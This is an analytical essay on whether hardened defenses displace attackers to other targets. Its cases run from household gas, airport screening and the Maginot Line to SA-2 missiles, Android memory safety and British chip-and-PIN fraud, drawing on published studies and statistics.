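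These figures are strong evidence against the hydraulic theory, in which a blocked impulse always finds another outlet. Few motives seem stronger than the wish to die, yet most people who would have died by gas didn't switch to another method, probably because a suicidal crisis often passes. Gas was in nearly every kitchen and required no preparation, so removing it gave people time for the crisis to pass.

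The household gas case shows that substitution isn't automatic, but it can't show how often an organized adversary that wants a substitute will find one. A person in crisis usually acts alone and without a plan that can survive a delay, while a terrorist group can wait a year, study the new defense and assign someone to find a way around it.

### Hijackers, hostage-takers and fortified embassies

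Terrorist groups come closer to that kind of adversary. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, hijackers seized dozens of American airliners, and many demanded to fly to Cuba. In January 1973 the United States began screening all airline passengers for weapons. In his 1978 article *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking*, the economist William Landes counted 11 hijackings from 1973 to 1976 and estimated that there would have been another 41 to 67 if screening had not begun and hijackers had been no more likely to get caught than in 1972.

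In February 1973 the United States and Cuba also agreed to prosecute or return hijackers, which made the most popular destination much less attractive. Because this agreement and the introduction of screening came a few weeks apart, their effects are hard to separate using American statistics alone.

In their 1993 paper *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Walter Enders and Todd Sandler examined whether would-be hijackers did something else instead, which Landes hadn't asked. They took quarterly counts of international terrorist incidents from 1968 to 1988 and sorted them by type, such as hijackings, other hostage-takings and assassinations. They used a vector autoregression, a statistical model that predicts the count of each type from the recent counts of all the types. If hijackings suddenly fall below the prediction when metal detectors arrive and kidnappings rise above it,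 that suggests attackers switched from one to the other.

They found that hijackings fell after airports installed metal detectors, but hostage-takings that didn't involve aircraft increased. They also found that after the United States began to fortify its embassies in 1976, there were fewer attacks on the buildings and more assassinations of officials outside them. Both shifts make sense, because a group that wants hostages to exchange can take them from a plane, a building or a car, and diplomats eventually have to leave the embassy.

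Each policy began only once, so the model can't separate the effect of metal detectors from that of other changes in early 1973, including the agreement with Cuba. Terrorist groups also rise and decline for reasons unrelated to airports. For a 2006 review, Cynthia Lum, Leslie Kennedy and Alison Sherley searched more than 20,000 publications on counterterrorism and found only seven evaluations that were even moderately rigorous. They agreed with Enders and Sandler that metal detectors had reduced hijackings and that other attacks had increased. But they did not find that fortifying embassies and protecting diplomats reduced attacks on them, so that part of Enders and Sandler's result is less secure.

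Even if the substitution was real, the residual value of these defenses depends on how many attacks of each kind they prevented and caused, and on how deadly those attacks were, so counting incidents isn't enough to show that it was positive. A hijacking endangers a planeload of people, but many hijackings ended without a death, whereas every successful assassination kills someone. Diverting attackers from embassies to individual diplomats could therefore lead to more deaths. It could also save lives, because a single attack on a building can kill many people. Truck bombs at two American embassies in East Africa killed more than 200 people in 1998.

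#### Whether hardening makes attacks deadlier

Attackers who still go for a hardened target might also become more dangerous. They may bring more people and bigger weapons, or the defense may screen out amateurs and leave only the most capable groups. Henda Hsu and David McDowall tested this in a 2017 article, *Does Target-hardening Result in Deadlier Terrorist Attacks against Protected Targets?*, and found no consistent evidence that it does. This is reassuring about the airports and embassies themselves, but the article did not test the attacks that moved elsewhere, which matter most for a defense that attackers avoid.

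Newer reviews haven't filled that gap. Evaluators have rarely studied changes of target or tactics, the kinds of displacement that Enders and Sandler reported. CREST also notes that evaluators seldom compared the harm a measure caused with the harm it prevented, a comparison it considers more important than whether displacement occurred.

### Strength of motive and closeness of the substitute

The Bogotá researchers suggested that a lasting motive makes offenders more likely to move. The cases in this section allow a rough check of that idea, because they involve people ranging from teenagers who wanted a ride to those who were prepared to die.

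| Defense | What people wanted | Nearest substitute | Apparent displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locks on all West German cars | A ride or money | Mopeds | Perhaps some, to mopeds |
| Locks on new British cars | A ride or money | An older car | Some, perhaps all |
| Hidden LoJack, United States | Mostly money | None that thieves could identify | None found |
| Publicized LoJack, Mexico | Mostly parts to sell | The same model in another state | 18 percent to the same models |
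| Safer household gas | To die | Another method | About 14 percent |
| Airport screening | Escape, ransom or political demands | Other hostage-taking | Some, amount uncertain |
| Fortified embassies | To hurt or pressure a government | Officials outside | Some, amount uncertain |

Strength of motive doesn't explain these differences well. Thieves in West Germany and Britain presumably had much the same motives, as did professional car thieves in the United States and Mexico, but the results differed within each pair. The wish to die was probably the strongest motive in the table, but it led to little substitution in England and Wales.

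The closeness of the substitute explains these results better. British thieves could use the same skills on an older car parked on the same street, while West German joyriders had to settle for mopeds. This explanation risks being circular, since it is easy to call a substitute close after learning that people used it. The Mexican study avoids this problem because researchers can measure distance in advance. Thefts of the same Ford models rose sharply in the nearest states without LoJack but did not detectably increase in the distant ones, although parts dealers wanted the cars just as much.

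What counts as a close substitute depends on what the attacker wants. A hijacker who wanted to get to Cuba had no use for a kidnapped diplomat, but a group that wanted its members released from prison might have found the diplomat just as useful as the plane. Laura Dugan, Gary LaFree and Alex Piquero found a similar divide in their 2005 study *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, which covered 1,101 attempted hijackings worldwide from 1931 to 2003. Metal detectors and police at checkpoints made new attempts less likely overall, but none of the policies they tested had a significant effect on terrorist hijackings when these were analyzed separately. An effect is harder to detect in the smaller number of terrorist hijackings, but measures that stopped many people who wanted to be flown somewhere may also have done much less against organized groups.

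## Military history: the Maginot Line and North Vietnam's missiles

Terrorist groups can study a defense and look for a way around it, but they leave few records of how they chose. Armies leave many more, so historians can read both sides' plans, orders and memoirs and trace how an attacker with a professional staff and months to prepare picked one route over another. Historians can't observe how Germany's 1940 attack on France would have gone without the Maginot Line. The Maginot Line and North Vietnam's missiles are also famous partly because of their outcomes, so historians can use them to learn how an avoided defense succeeds or fails in war, but not to estimate how often it does.

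### What France wanted from the Maginot Line

The Maginot Line was a system of forts, gun positions and obstacles that France built in the 1930s, mainly along its border with Germany. *What Was The Maginot Line?* (2025), by the historian Kevin Passmore, describes its largest fort, Hackenberg, which had a crew of about a thousand, lay up to 96 meters underground and covered the most direct route from Germany to Paris. The line cost about six billion francs, roughly seven billion euros today, according to History Today's review, *'The Maginot Line' by Kevin Passmore*. It stopped near the Belgian border, where France fortified only a few key points.

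French planners were short of soldiers. Jacobsen, Levine and Schwabe (1985) explain in *Contingency Plans for War in Western Europe, 1920-1940* that France cut military service to one year in the late 1920s, which left it with a small peacetime army. Its generals feared that Germany's standing forces would attack before France could call up its reserves. Forts would let a few men hold the border while the rest of the army mobilized. They would also save lives for the long war of attrition that France hoped to win with its allies.

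It is less clear whether the planners also meant to steer the Germans into Belgium. HowStuffWorks' *Why the Massive Maginot Line Failed to Stop Hitler* quotes the historian Kirchubel, who says the line was part of a plan to force a German attack through that country. Ariel Roth takes a similar view in Slater (2018), *3 Graphics That Explain the Maginot Line*. EBSCO's *Maginot Line Is Built* adds a diplomatic motive. Britain had entered the war in 1914 to protect Belgium, and the French believed another German attack there might be the only way to get British help again. But Jacobsen and colleagues can explain the line by the shortage of soldiers and the fear of sudden attack, without any plan to divert the Germans.

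Historians agree more about what the French expected than about what they intended. French commanders thought the Germans would come through Belgium, and they wanted to fight there. That would keep the fighting off French soil and away from the country's industrial north, and it would add about 20 Belgian divisions to the Allied side. But Belgium had declared itself neutral in 1936, and the French forts risked diverting a German attack onto its territory.

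### The German attack in May 1940

The French commander, General Maurice Gamelin, planned to rush his best troops into Belgium as soon as the Germans attacked. *Trying Not to Lose It* (Shuster, 2023) describes three versions of the plan. In September 1939 Gamelin intended to hold the Escaut River and keep much of the French Seventh Army in reserve near Reims. In November he moved the defensive line 65 to 95 kilometers farther east, to the Dyle River, and put the whole Seventh Army into it. In March 1940 he extended that army's advance to Breda, in the Netherlands. He relied on the Maginot Line in the south and used troops sparingly in the Ardennes, the rugged forest between the forts and the armies bound for Belgium.

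The Germans had also planned at first to make their main attack through Belgium and the Netherlands. Hitler found this too predictable and adopted General Erich von Manstein's idea of sending the main armored force through the Ardennes. Manstein later explained that the Germans "just did the obvious thing; we attacked the enemy's weakest point."

On May 10, German forces crossed the borders of Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands. The attack in the north was real and looked like the one Gamelin expected, so he sent the best French and British forces to meet it. These forces held the German tanks on the Belgian plains. Meanwhile, according to TheCollector's *Why Did the Maginot Line Fail to Stop the 1940 Invasion of France?*, about 45 German divisions, including most of the armored ones, were moving through the Ardennes. They were heading for Sedan, a French town on the Meuse River, where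 reservists with outdated equipment defended the bank.

On May 13, German infantry crossed the Meuse at Sedan and at two other places. Armored divisions then drove west to the English Channel and cut off the Allied armies in Belgium. About 338,000 troops escaped by sea from Dunkirk. The Germans next broke through on the Somme and Aisne rivers, spread out across France and surrounded the Maginot Line from behind. France asked for peace about five weeks after the invasion began.

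The forts had mixed results in combat. On June 14, six German divisions attacked one stretch of the line with heavy artillery and forced the French to retreat. Other garrisons were still holding out when the fighting ended. A plaque at the fort of Schoenenbourg honors soldiers who were "handed over" on July 1 without having been defeated. According to a book review in Small Wars Journal, the French held off an Italian invasion on the southern part of the line. But by June the Germans had already won the campaign elsewhere.

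### What the line achieved and what failed

The line did much of what its planners wanted. It protected France while the army mobilized in September 1939, and in May 1940 the Germans didn't take the direct route to Paris. So the first claim made for avoided defenses, that they leave attackers fewer routes, holds up fairly well here. The diversion might even have worked as Gamelin hoped if the Germans had kept to their original plan, because their main attack would have met his best troops. History Today judges that this attack would not have been so immediately disastrous for France.

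The French failed to watch the routes that remained. Hitler's opponents inside the German military gave them good intelligence, which Jacobsen and colleagues think made the French too confident that they understood German plans. Repeated false alarms over the winter also made the real warnings harder to pick out. Once the attack began, the Allies were weak in the air, had trouble communicating and couldn't locate the main German force in time.

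They also failed to hold those routes. The fortifications around Sedan were there only to delay the Germans until reinforcements arrived. This is a reasonable use of a weak defense if there are reinforcements to send, but Gamelin had assigned the army that might have reinforced Sedan to the far end of his front, in the Netherlands. He had blocked one route and massed his forces on a second, but the Germans could take a third. Steering an attacker is risky because a defender who feels sure where the attack will come has an excuse to strip troops from everywhere else, and an attacker who can guess what the defender expects can use a smaller attack there as bait.

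The line also probably saved less manpower than its planners had hoped. According to Passmore, nearly half of France's two million front-line troops were serving on it at any given time during the war. *Was the Maginot line really such a failure?*, in The Critic, reports his view that the line had too many men in it, though it was neither in the wrong place nor disproportionately expensive. A defense that attackers avoid can therefore do harm even if nobody gets through it, because the soldiers in it aren't available where the attack comes, as at Sedan.

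Residual value concerns expected harm, so the Maginot Line's was greater than the near-zero value that France's almost total defeat suggests. Before May 1940 there was a real chance that the Germans would attack through central Belgium or that Gamelin would keep his reserve, and in either case the forts would have been worth a good deal. Nobody can say how much, because the campaign happened only once.

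### Whether the line made the French passive

For decades, many people believed that the line did worse damage by symbolizing and encouraging an obsession with defense than by tying up troops. In their view, French leaders relied on fortifications while the Germans learned to fight a war of movement. In *Bunker Mentality*, Vinen shows how the line became a subject of bitter humor with a story from the politician Pierre Mendès France, who recalled that a group of Parisian ladies had raised money to plant roses along it to cheer up the soldiers.

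Passmore rejects the idea of a "Maginot mentality". His best evidence is the advance into Belgium, the fatal move of the campaign, which an army that refused to leave its bunkers would hardly have made. He says the advance came out of a long dispute over doctrine and owed much to a rejection of defensiveness, although the line's importance within the French army hampered it. He also traces the charge of defeatism to supporters of Charles de Gaulle, who had argued for mobile warfare before the war and dominated French politics after it. The leaders of the wartime Vichy government had many reasons to blame their predecessors but never attributed the defeat to the line.

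Passmore seems to be right about the generals, but part of the older criticism still holds. The Allies expected to stay on the defensive for about two years while they built up their strength, and Shuster argues that they had given little thought to how they would win. This left the Germans free to choose when and where to attack. Still, the line probably didn't cause the Allies' caution. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute both the line and the caution to the same shortage of men, money and political support, and a France without forts would still have had an army of one-year conscripts.

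The French high command left Sedan exposed because it thought the forest and the river would slow an attacker down. Many French civilians seem to have believed that the Maginot Line made them safe, but their false sense of security wasn't the reason.

### Missiles that pushed aircraft down to the guns

In North Vietnam, the route that a new defense left open was already dangerous. The United States began a sustained bombing campaign there, Operation Rolling Thunder, in March 1965. The North Vietnamese had few jets and no antiaircraft missiles, but they had about 1,200 antiaircraft guns, and nearly 2,000 within six months. According to Werrell's *Archie to SAM*, a history of ground-based air defense, American pilots first used the fast, low approaches they had practiced for nuclear war. When losses to gunfire grew too heavy, they approached at 15,000 to 20,000 feet instead and dived on their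 targets.

Flying higher was safer but made the bombing less accurate. By one estimate that Werrell cites, the typical miss grew from under 300 feet to over 500. A pilot then needs nearly three times as many bombs for the same chance of hitting a small target.

On July 24, 1965, a missile exploded among four American F-4 fighters flying at about 23,000 feet, destroying one and damaging the other three (Barker 1994, *The SA-2 and Wild Weasel*). The missile was an SA-2, a 35-foot Soviet weapon guided by ground radar. Pilots could no longer count on being safe at altitudes that most guns couldn't reach.

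However, the early SA-2 couldn't hit aircraft below about 3,000 feet, according to Nalty's *Electronic Countermeasures in the Air War Against North Vietnam*, an official Air Force history. Pilots began flying low again to avoid the missiles and came under fire from guns of several sizes, which the North Vietnamese had put around the missile batteries and other likely targets to cover the low altitudes. If each altitude counts as a route, the missiles pushed pilots from the high route to a low one that was already defended.

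Light and medium guns shot down 90 percent of the American aircraft lost from the start of Rolling Thunder to the end of 1965. During the whole war, the United States lost about 1,100 aircraft over North Vietnam, 72 percent of them to guns, 19 percent to missiles and 8 percent to enemy fighters. Judged by these shares alone, the missiles might seem a poor investment.

The same shares also don't prove that the missiles pushed aircraft toward the guns. The 1965 figure includes almost five months before the first missile hit anything, when guns naturally caused most of the losses. Pilots' accounts are better evidence. *The Crucible of Vietnam* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2013) reports that Merrill McPeak, who flew in Vietnam and later commanded the Air Force, thought the compromises needed to cope with missiles had made American aircraft more vulnerable to guns and fighters.

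### Virtual attrition

The missiles also weakened American raids without hitting anything. Bryan Clark, in *"Virtual Attrition" and Victory in Maritime Warfare*, distinguishes actual attrition, in which the defender destroys the attacker's forces, from virtual attrition, in which the attacker loses effectiveness by having to avoid or suppress a defense. The SA-2 is one of his main examples of virtual attrition. Each of the early missiles had less than a 10 percent chance of bringing down an aircraft, but American planners couldn't ignore them. By the end of Rolling Thunder in 1968, half the aircraft in a typical raid were there for electronic warfare or to fight off enemy planes. Most of these were converted fighters or fighter-bombers that could otherwise have carried bombs, so Clark reckons the SA-2 in effect halved the American strike force.

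That probably overstates the missile's effect. American raids already needed escorts against North Vietnamese fighters before the SA-2 arrived, and some of the aircraft in Clark's half were doing that job. But the burden was heavy, and it grew. The United States resumed large-scale bombing of the North in 1972, and from April to October the Air Force flew 9,315 sorties (single flights by one aircraft). Only 2,346 of them directly attacked a target. For every aircraft that dropped bombs, about three others were jamming radars, escorting the bombers, attacking missile sites or otherwise helping, not counting tankers and reconnaissance planes.

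Virtual attrition can occasionally decide a battle. At Dien Bien Phu in 1954, the Vietminh, the Communist-led independence movement, besieged French troops who depended on supplies from the air. Vietminh guns shot down 48 French aircraft, but they did at least as much damage by forcing the others to fly higher. More than half of the supplies then missed the garrison and fell to the Vietminh, who could use the French artillery shells in their captured guns.

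A weapon can have this effect even if it rarely hits anything. In 1972 the North Vietnamese introduced the SA-7, a missile that one soldier could fire from the shoulder. Between late April and the start of September they fired 351 at American aircraft and brought down 26. To avoid the missiles, pilots flew faster and higher, which made them less effective, and some slow aircraft, such as the A-1, became too vulnerable to use.

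Virtual attrition is limited because an attacker can always ignore a defense and accept the losses. A sensible commander will take precautions against missiles only as long as the precautions are less of a burden than the losses they prevent. A missile would therefore cause little virtual attrition once the attacker realized it was harmless. The SA-2 kept tying up American aircraft because it would have shot down many more of them if their crews had stopped taking precautions.

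### How American countermeasures reduced the effect

The simplest countermeasure was to dodge. The SA-2 was designed to hit high-flying bombers that held a steady course, and fighter pilots learned that they could dive toward a missile and then pull up too sharply for it to follow. This worked only if they saw the missile in time, so commanders told them not to fly just above clouds, which could hide one. Later, aircraft carried receivers that warned pilots when a missile radar was tracking them.

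Attacking the missile sites was harder. Three days after the first loss, 46 American fighter-bombers attacked two sites. Guns shot down three of them, two more collided, and the CIA reported that the aircraft had bombed the wrong targets. From November 1965 the Air Force used aircraft called Wild Weasels, which could detect missile radars and guide attacks on them. They flew in about five minutes ahead of a raid and kept the missile crews busy, so the other aircraft could fly at 4,000 to 6,000 feet, above the range of the lightest guns.

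The Wild Weasels soon began firing missiles that homed in on radar signals. North Vietnamese crews responded by turning their radars on only briefly, and the homing missiles' success rate fell from 28 percent in 1966 to 18 percent in early 1967. Crews also learned to aim by eye. One site could then turn on its radar to draw the pilots' attention while another tracked them optically, without transmitting, and fired from a different direction. But optical aiming required clear weather, and crews that kept their radars off most of the time were less likely to hit anything. The Wild Weasels could therefore protect a raid without destroying any sites, so the North Vietnamese suffered virtual attrition too.

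Jamming made the biggest difference. From January 1967, Air Force fighters over North Vietnam carried pods that jammed the radars, which let them fly at 10,000 to 17,000 feet, above the light and medium guns. The Navy didn't adopt the pods. In the first nine months of 1967, the Air Force units that had them lost five aircraft in the most heavily defended area, around Hanoi and Haiphong, while the Navy lost about 20 there. Missiles caused about a sixth of the Air Force's losses and half of the Navy's, so the Air Force lost roughly one aircraft to missiles and four to other causes, while the Navy lost about ten to each.

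This comparison is the closest thing to a control group in the case. The Air Force lost fewer planes to missiles and also fewer to guns and fighters, which makes sense if fear of missiles had been keeping pilots low. The comparison is rough because the two services flew different aircraft against different targets, and the counts aren't adjusted for the number of missions each flew.

The number of missiles the North Vietnamese fired for each aircraft they hit also rose steeply. The table combines Werrell's yearly figures with ratios calculated from his totals for 1972.

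| Period | Missiles fired per US aircraft shot down |
|---|---|
| 1965 | 18 |
| 1966 | 35 |
| 1967 | 57 |
| 1968 | 107 |
| April to October 1972 | 60 |
| December 18 to 29, 1972 | 71 |

These are American figures, and North Vietnamese ones differ widely. For the bombing of December 1972, the North Vietnamese claimed to have shot down 81 aircraft, including 38 B-52 heavy bombers, while the United States recorded 27 losses, including 15 B-52s. The North Vietnamese fired 1,285 missiles, or about 34 for each B-52 shot down by their count and 86 by the American count. Smithsonian Magazine describes a missile officer who remembered seeing an F-105 fighter-bomber explode on a day when American records show no such loss, though one did go down the day before. The American totals are probably more accurate because an air force knows which of its planes didn't come back, though it may be less sure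 whether a missile or a gun hit them.

A rising number of missiles per hit doesn't show that the missiles were losing value at the same rate. The ratio rose largely because of the jamming, the dodging and the Wild Weasels, and the Americans had to keep spending resources on all three. Still, the countermeasures must have been worth having. An Air Force officer estimated that the electronic ones reduced losses by 25 percent, and a Navy officer said 80 percent. Without them, losses would have been a third higher by the first estimate and five times as high by the second. Nalty concludes that they and the Wild Weasels restored a balance that favored the attackers. The pods were a fairly small burden on the aircraft, as early versions weighed 200 pounds or less.

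Better bombs also helped by reducing the number of flights that had to face the defenses. American pilots had flown 871 sorties against the Thanh Hoa Bridge and lost 11 aircraft without putting it out of action. In May 1972, four flights of F-4s with guided bombs brought down one of its spans without losing anyone.

The missiles quickly became deadly again in December 1972, when the attackers were careless. For three nights the B-52s came in along the same path and, after dropping their bombs, made the same sharp turn, which weakened their jamming. The North Vietnamese fired volleys of missiles at the turning point and shot down nine B-52s. The Air Force then varied its routes, altitudes and timing and dropped far more chaff, strips of metal that confuse radar. It lost six more B-52s over the remaining eight nights of bombing. By December 29 the North Vietnamese had run out of missiles.

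### Why the two defenses had such different results

The missiles drove aircraft toward guns already in place, while the Maginot Line left the Germans a gap held by reservists with old equipment. Similarly, in the warehouse example, the steel door was worth much more once there was a guard at the skylight. The North Vietnamese didn't need a brilliant plan, because they had the guns first and the missiles then closed off the altitudes where pilots had gone to escape them. The French built the strong part of their defense first and never gave the rest enough troops.

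The attackers also differed in how often they had to get through. American aircraft had to return to North Vietnam thousands of times, and the missiles made them bring extra escorts and bomb less accurately on each raid. Over several years, this prevented a great deal of bombing. The missiles didn't stop the campaign, but they made it slower and more expensive. The Germans needed to cross the Meuse only once, so making the Ardennes a more tiring route than the road to Paris was of little use to France if they could still get through.

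Both sides in Vietnam also had time to correct their mistakes. The Americans lost aircraft for a year and a half before they had a jamming pod that worked well, and the North Vietnamese kept changing how they used their radars. The French had three days between the first German border crossings and the crossing at Sedan, and used them to move their best armies into Belgium.

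## Records of attacks on hardened computers and payment cards

Hackers and card thieves, like the Americans bombing North Vietnam, attack repeatedly and change their methods when a defense hinders them. Security companies and banks have counted such attacks for years, so researchers can use their records to study attackers over a far longer period than a policing experiment covers.

However, these records leave out attacks that nobody noticed or reported. Britain's statistics office, the ONS, found that victims reported only about one in seven frauds to the police or the national reporting center in the year to March 2019. A count can therefore fall because a defense worked or because attackers learned to hide. Other changes can also coincide with a new defense. While British banks were putting chips in payment cards, their customers were starting to shop online, and some thieves would have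 followed them online even without the chips.

### Browsers, phones and corporate equipment

A zero-day is a software flaw that attackers exploit before a fix is available. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), the latest annual review from Google's threat intelligence group, counted 90 zero-days in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. The annual total has stayed between 60 and 100 for about five years.

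During that time, companies have hardened browsers and phones. A browser, for example, opens web pages in a sandbox, a closed-off area that keeps a malicious page away from the rest of the device. Browsers accounted for less than 10 percent of zero-days in 2025, a marked drop from 2021 and 2022. Corporate software and equipment accounted for a record 43 zero-days in 2025, up from 36 in 2024, and a record 48 percent of the total. The count for phones fell from 17 in 2023 to 9 in 2024, then rose to 15 in 2025.

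A rising count of flaws can mean that a defense is making attackers work harder, because one attack may need several flaws. To take over a modern phone, for example, an attacker may need one flaw to run code in the browser, another to escape the sandbox and a third to control the operating system. Five methods of attack that need three flaws each add as much to the count as 15 methods that need one. Charrier and colleagues found several such chains of three or more flaws in 2025, and give these as one reason for the rise in the phone count. Since the count doesn't measure attacks or victims, the apparent move from browsers to corporate equipment isn't enough to show that defenders as a whole gained nothing.

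The sandbox escapes of 2025 are clearer evidence that attackers went around a defense. Some attackers in earlier years had used flaws in the browser's sandbox itself, but all the 2025 escapes that Charrier and colleagues analyzed used flaws in the operating system or in software for particular graphics chips. An exploit for one company's graphics chip doesn't work on phones with another company's chip, so an attacker who relies on it can reach fewer people.

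Other attackers found it easier to target a service on Samsung phones that automatically scanned the owner's pictures with image software lacking several standard protections. Attackers could send a malicious image over WhatsApp and, if the owner downloaded it, use a single flaw to reach every photo and video on the phone. These were valuable enough that the attackers didn't need to break through the phone's stronger defenses.

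#### Why the pattern may have changed

Charrier and colleagues think the fall in browser zero-days suggests that hardening works, but they also think attackers have become better at hiding. Changes in detection can also raise the count, as they did for phones in 2025, when researchers recovered more complete chains of flaws than in earlier years. Old totals change as more incidents come to light. VPN Central's *Google tracked 90 exploited zero-days in 2025, with enterprise targets rising fast* notes that Google's figure for 2024 was originally 75 and later became 78.

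Attackers also want different things. In 2025, for the first time, Charrier and colleagues attributed more zero-days to companies that sell spyware than to governments' own espionage groups. The spyware companies kept attacking phones and browsers, presumably because their customers want a particular person's messages, which are hard to get from a corporate firewall. For spies seeking a company's secrets, an employee's browser and the company's firewall are closer substitutes. Just over half of the zero-days attributed to government espionage groups were in security products and edge devices, the equipment that connects a company's network to the internet.

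Even so, the figures don't show that these groups moved because browsers got harder to attack. Companies have been adding software and equipment, and a single flaw in it can give an attacker access to a whole network. Spies would want to exploit such flaws even if browsers had stayed easy to attack.

#### Devices that defenders can't see into

If spies did move from browsers to edge devices, the move was probably bad for the companies they attacked. The new route doesn't seem much harder. Many of the flaws in edge devices are simple, such as failures to check input that let an attacker slip in a command for the device to run. Exploiting them can be easier than using the memory tricks that attackers often use against browsers. There are exceptions, such as a set of attack tools for a SonicWall remote-access device that combined several flaws, some of which the company had already fixed. A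 compromised device can also do more harm than a compromised browser, because it often has privileged access to other systems.

Edge devices also pose the strongest challenge to the hope that attackers will be easier to catch on the routes that remain. Most of these devices can't run the monitoring software that companies use on ordinary computers to spot intruders and collect evidence. Charrier and colleagues identified 14 zero-days in edge devices in 2025, but they think the true number is higher because so many attacks go undetected. Chinese espionage groups have used such devices to stay inside networks for long periods.

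A company that protects its employees' browsers but neglects its firewall leaves attackers a weakly guarded route into its network. Better browsers can still have a large residual value for everyone else. Someone browsing at home has no corporate network to attack instead, so an attacker who gives up on the browser may have no equally good route to that person.

### Taking a class of flaws out of Android

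Many defenses leave flaws in place and make them harder to exploit. Google has instead tried to stop adding memory-safety flaws, the most dangerous kind, to Android, its phone operating system. These flaws let an attacker make a program read or write memory it shouldn't, often to run the attacker's own code. They are common in programs written in C and C++, which rely on programmers to manage memory correctly. The languages Java, Kotlin and Rust prevent most such mistakes automatically. Around 2019, Android's developers began to favor these languages for new code but left most of the old code alone.

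According to Google (2022), the number of serious memory-safety flaws found in Android each year fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022. Google (2024) projected 36 for 2024, based on the 27 found by September. Memory-safety flaws made up 76 percent of all Android flaws in 2019 and 24 percent in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that their share fell below 20 percent in 2025.

The number fell quickly even though most of Android was still in the older languages, because people gradually find and fix the flaws in old code. If a flaw lasts 2.5 years on average, the share that remains after t years is e^(−t/2.5), or about 14 percent after five years. Most flaws are therefore in new code, and the total shrinks once developers stop adding more. Britain's policy of putting steering locks only in new cars lacked this advantage, because an old car without a lock doesn't become harder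 to steal as it ages.

Google also improved its testing tools and added other protections during these years, which probably helped, but it says other projects that adopted the same measures didn't see a similar change. Vander Stoep also reports one memory-safety flaw in about five million lines of Rust, which developers caught before release, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million lines of C and C++. One flaw is too few for a precise estimate, but even if another hundred turned up, Rust's rate would still be about a fiftieth of the rate for C and C++.

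#### Whether other flaws took their place

The total number of flaws in Android's security bulletins stayed fairly steady at around 20 a month until 2022, so other flaws must have increased as memory-safety flaws declined. Dividing Google's counts by its percentages gives a rough estimate of the increase.

| Year | Memory-safety flaws | Other flaws (estimated) | Total (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
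| 2019 | 223 | 70 | 293 |
| 2022 | 85 | 151 | 236 |
| 2024 | 36 | 114 | 150 |

By 2022, the increase in other flaws had offset more than half of the fall in memory-safety flaws. These figures count flaws that Google's staff and outside researchers found, not attacks. Researchers who earn rewards for reporting flaws may have searched harder for other kinds once memory-safety flaws became scarce. Attackers could make the same switch, but the total number of flaws found still fell by about half between 2019 and 2024.

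Flaws unrelated to memory safety are usually less useful to an attacker. In 2022, memory-safety flaws made up 36 percent of the total but 86 percent of those with the highest severity rating and 89 percent of those that an attacker could exploit remotely. A typical flaw of another kind might give access to one type of information, and only to someone who already had an app on the phone. Getting the app onto the phone takes extra work and gives Google a chance to catch it, because Google scans apps before they enter its store and warns users about malicious ones.

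This is good evidence that the remaining ways to attack Android were harder to exploit, less harmful and easier to monitor. However, it comes mostly from Google's account of its own product, and it concerns what flaws would allow rather than the harm attackers did. Attackers also kept exploiting memory-safety flaws wherever they could. These flaws made up about 35 percent of the zero-days that Charrier and colleagues counted across all products in 2025, and the Samsung image software was written in C++, a language that allows them.

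### Chip and PIN

Between 2003 and 2006, British banks introduced chip and PIN to make stolen card information less useful. Before then, cards stored their details on a magnetic strip, which a thief could copy onto a fake card, and shoppers confirmed payments by signing. The chip is much harder to copy, and the PIN is a four-digit code that a thief shouldn't know.

The table shows losses on British cards, using payments industry figures published by UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, and by several news outlets. Remote purchase fraud is the use of stolen card details online, by phone or by mail. The amounts aren't adjusted for inflation.

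| Year | Counterfeit cards | Remote purchases | All card fraud as a share of card spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | £129.7m | £150.8m | 0.141% |
| 2006 | £98.6m | £212.7m | 0.095% |
| 2008 | £169.8m | £328.4m | 0.12% |
| 2016 | £36.9m | £432.3m | 0.084% |
| 2025 | £4.7m | £423.5m | 0.057% |

#### Why counterfeiting rose before it fell

Counterfeit fraud fell at first, but by 2008 it was 31 percent higher than in 2004. Anderson and Murdoch (2014) explain in *EMV* that chip and PIN let criminals steal PINs by tampering with shops' card readers. Shoppers had previously used their PINs only at cash machines. Most British chips also held a copy of the data on the magnetic strip, so a tampered reader could capture both. Criminals could then make a fake strip card and withdraw cash in countries where machines still accepted such cards.

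Counterfeit losses began their lasting decline in 2009. *UK bank fraud up by 11% in 2012*, a post on the security research blog Light Blue Touchpaper, reports that the industry credited the spread of chip readers abroad. By 2025 these losses were 96 percent lower than in 2004. An assessment of the chip after its first few years would have missed most of its benefit, which depended on other countries closing the route that British criminals had found.

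Losses on lost and stolen cards fell from £114.4 million in 2004, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, to £56.2 million in 2007, according to PYMNTS. By 2025 they had risen again to £109.8 million. Contactless payments accounted for £46.8 million of card fraud that year. Banks introduced them to make paying more convenient, but they usually don't require a PIN, so thieves can again use some stolen cards without one.

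#### How much fraud moved online

Anderson and Murdoch think criminals first responded to chip and PIN by moving online, where the chip offered almost no protection. Lecture slides from the University of Cambridge (2020) compare the change to bulldozing a floodplain, which sends the water down new channels. Remote purchase fraud more than doubled between 2004 and 2008.

The timing suggests that much of this growth would have happened without chip and PIN. Remote purchase fraud grew by 24 percent in 2004, when many shops were still switching over. Its growth slowed to 21 percent in 2005 and 16 percent in 2006, just as chip and PIN was making fraud harder in British shops. Remote purchase fraud then rose by 37 percent in 2007. Online card payments had increased fivefold between 1999 and 2004, which gave thieves a reason to go online whatever happened in shops.

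Finextra reports 2011 losses of £36.1 million from counterfeit cards, £50.1 million from lost and stolen cards and £220.9 million from remote purchases. Compared with 2004, the first two had fallen by a combined £158 million, while remote purchase fraud had risen by £70 million. Even if that whole increase were fraud displaced by chip and PIN, it would have offset less than half of the fall.

However, some of the apparent gain may have come from shifting losses to customers. The industry figures included losses to banks and merchants but not losses that banks refused to refund to customers. After chip and PIN arrived, banks often argued that a customer whose PIN had been used must have been careless or complicit, even though researchers had shown ways to use a stolen card without knowing its PIN. When shops began asking for a password after online checkout, some banks changed their terms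 to make customers liable for purchases approved that way. Light Blue Touchpaper suggests that this change could explain part of the fall in recorded online fraud after 2008.

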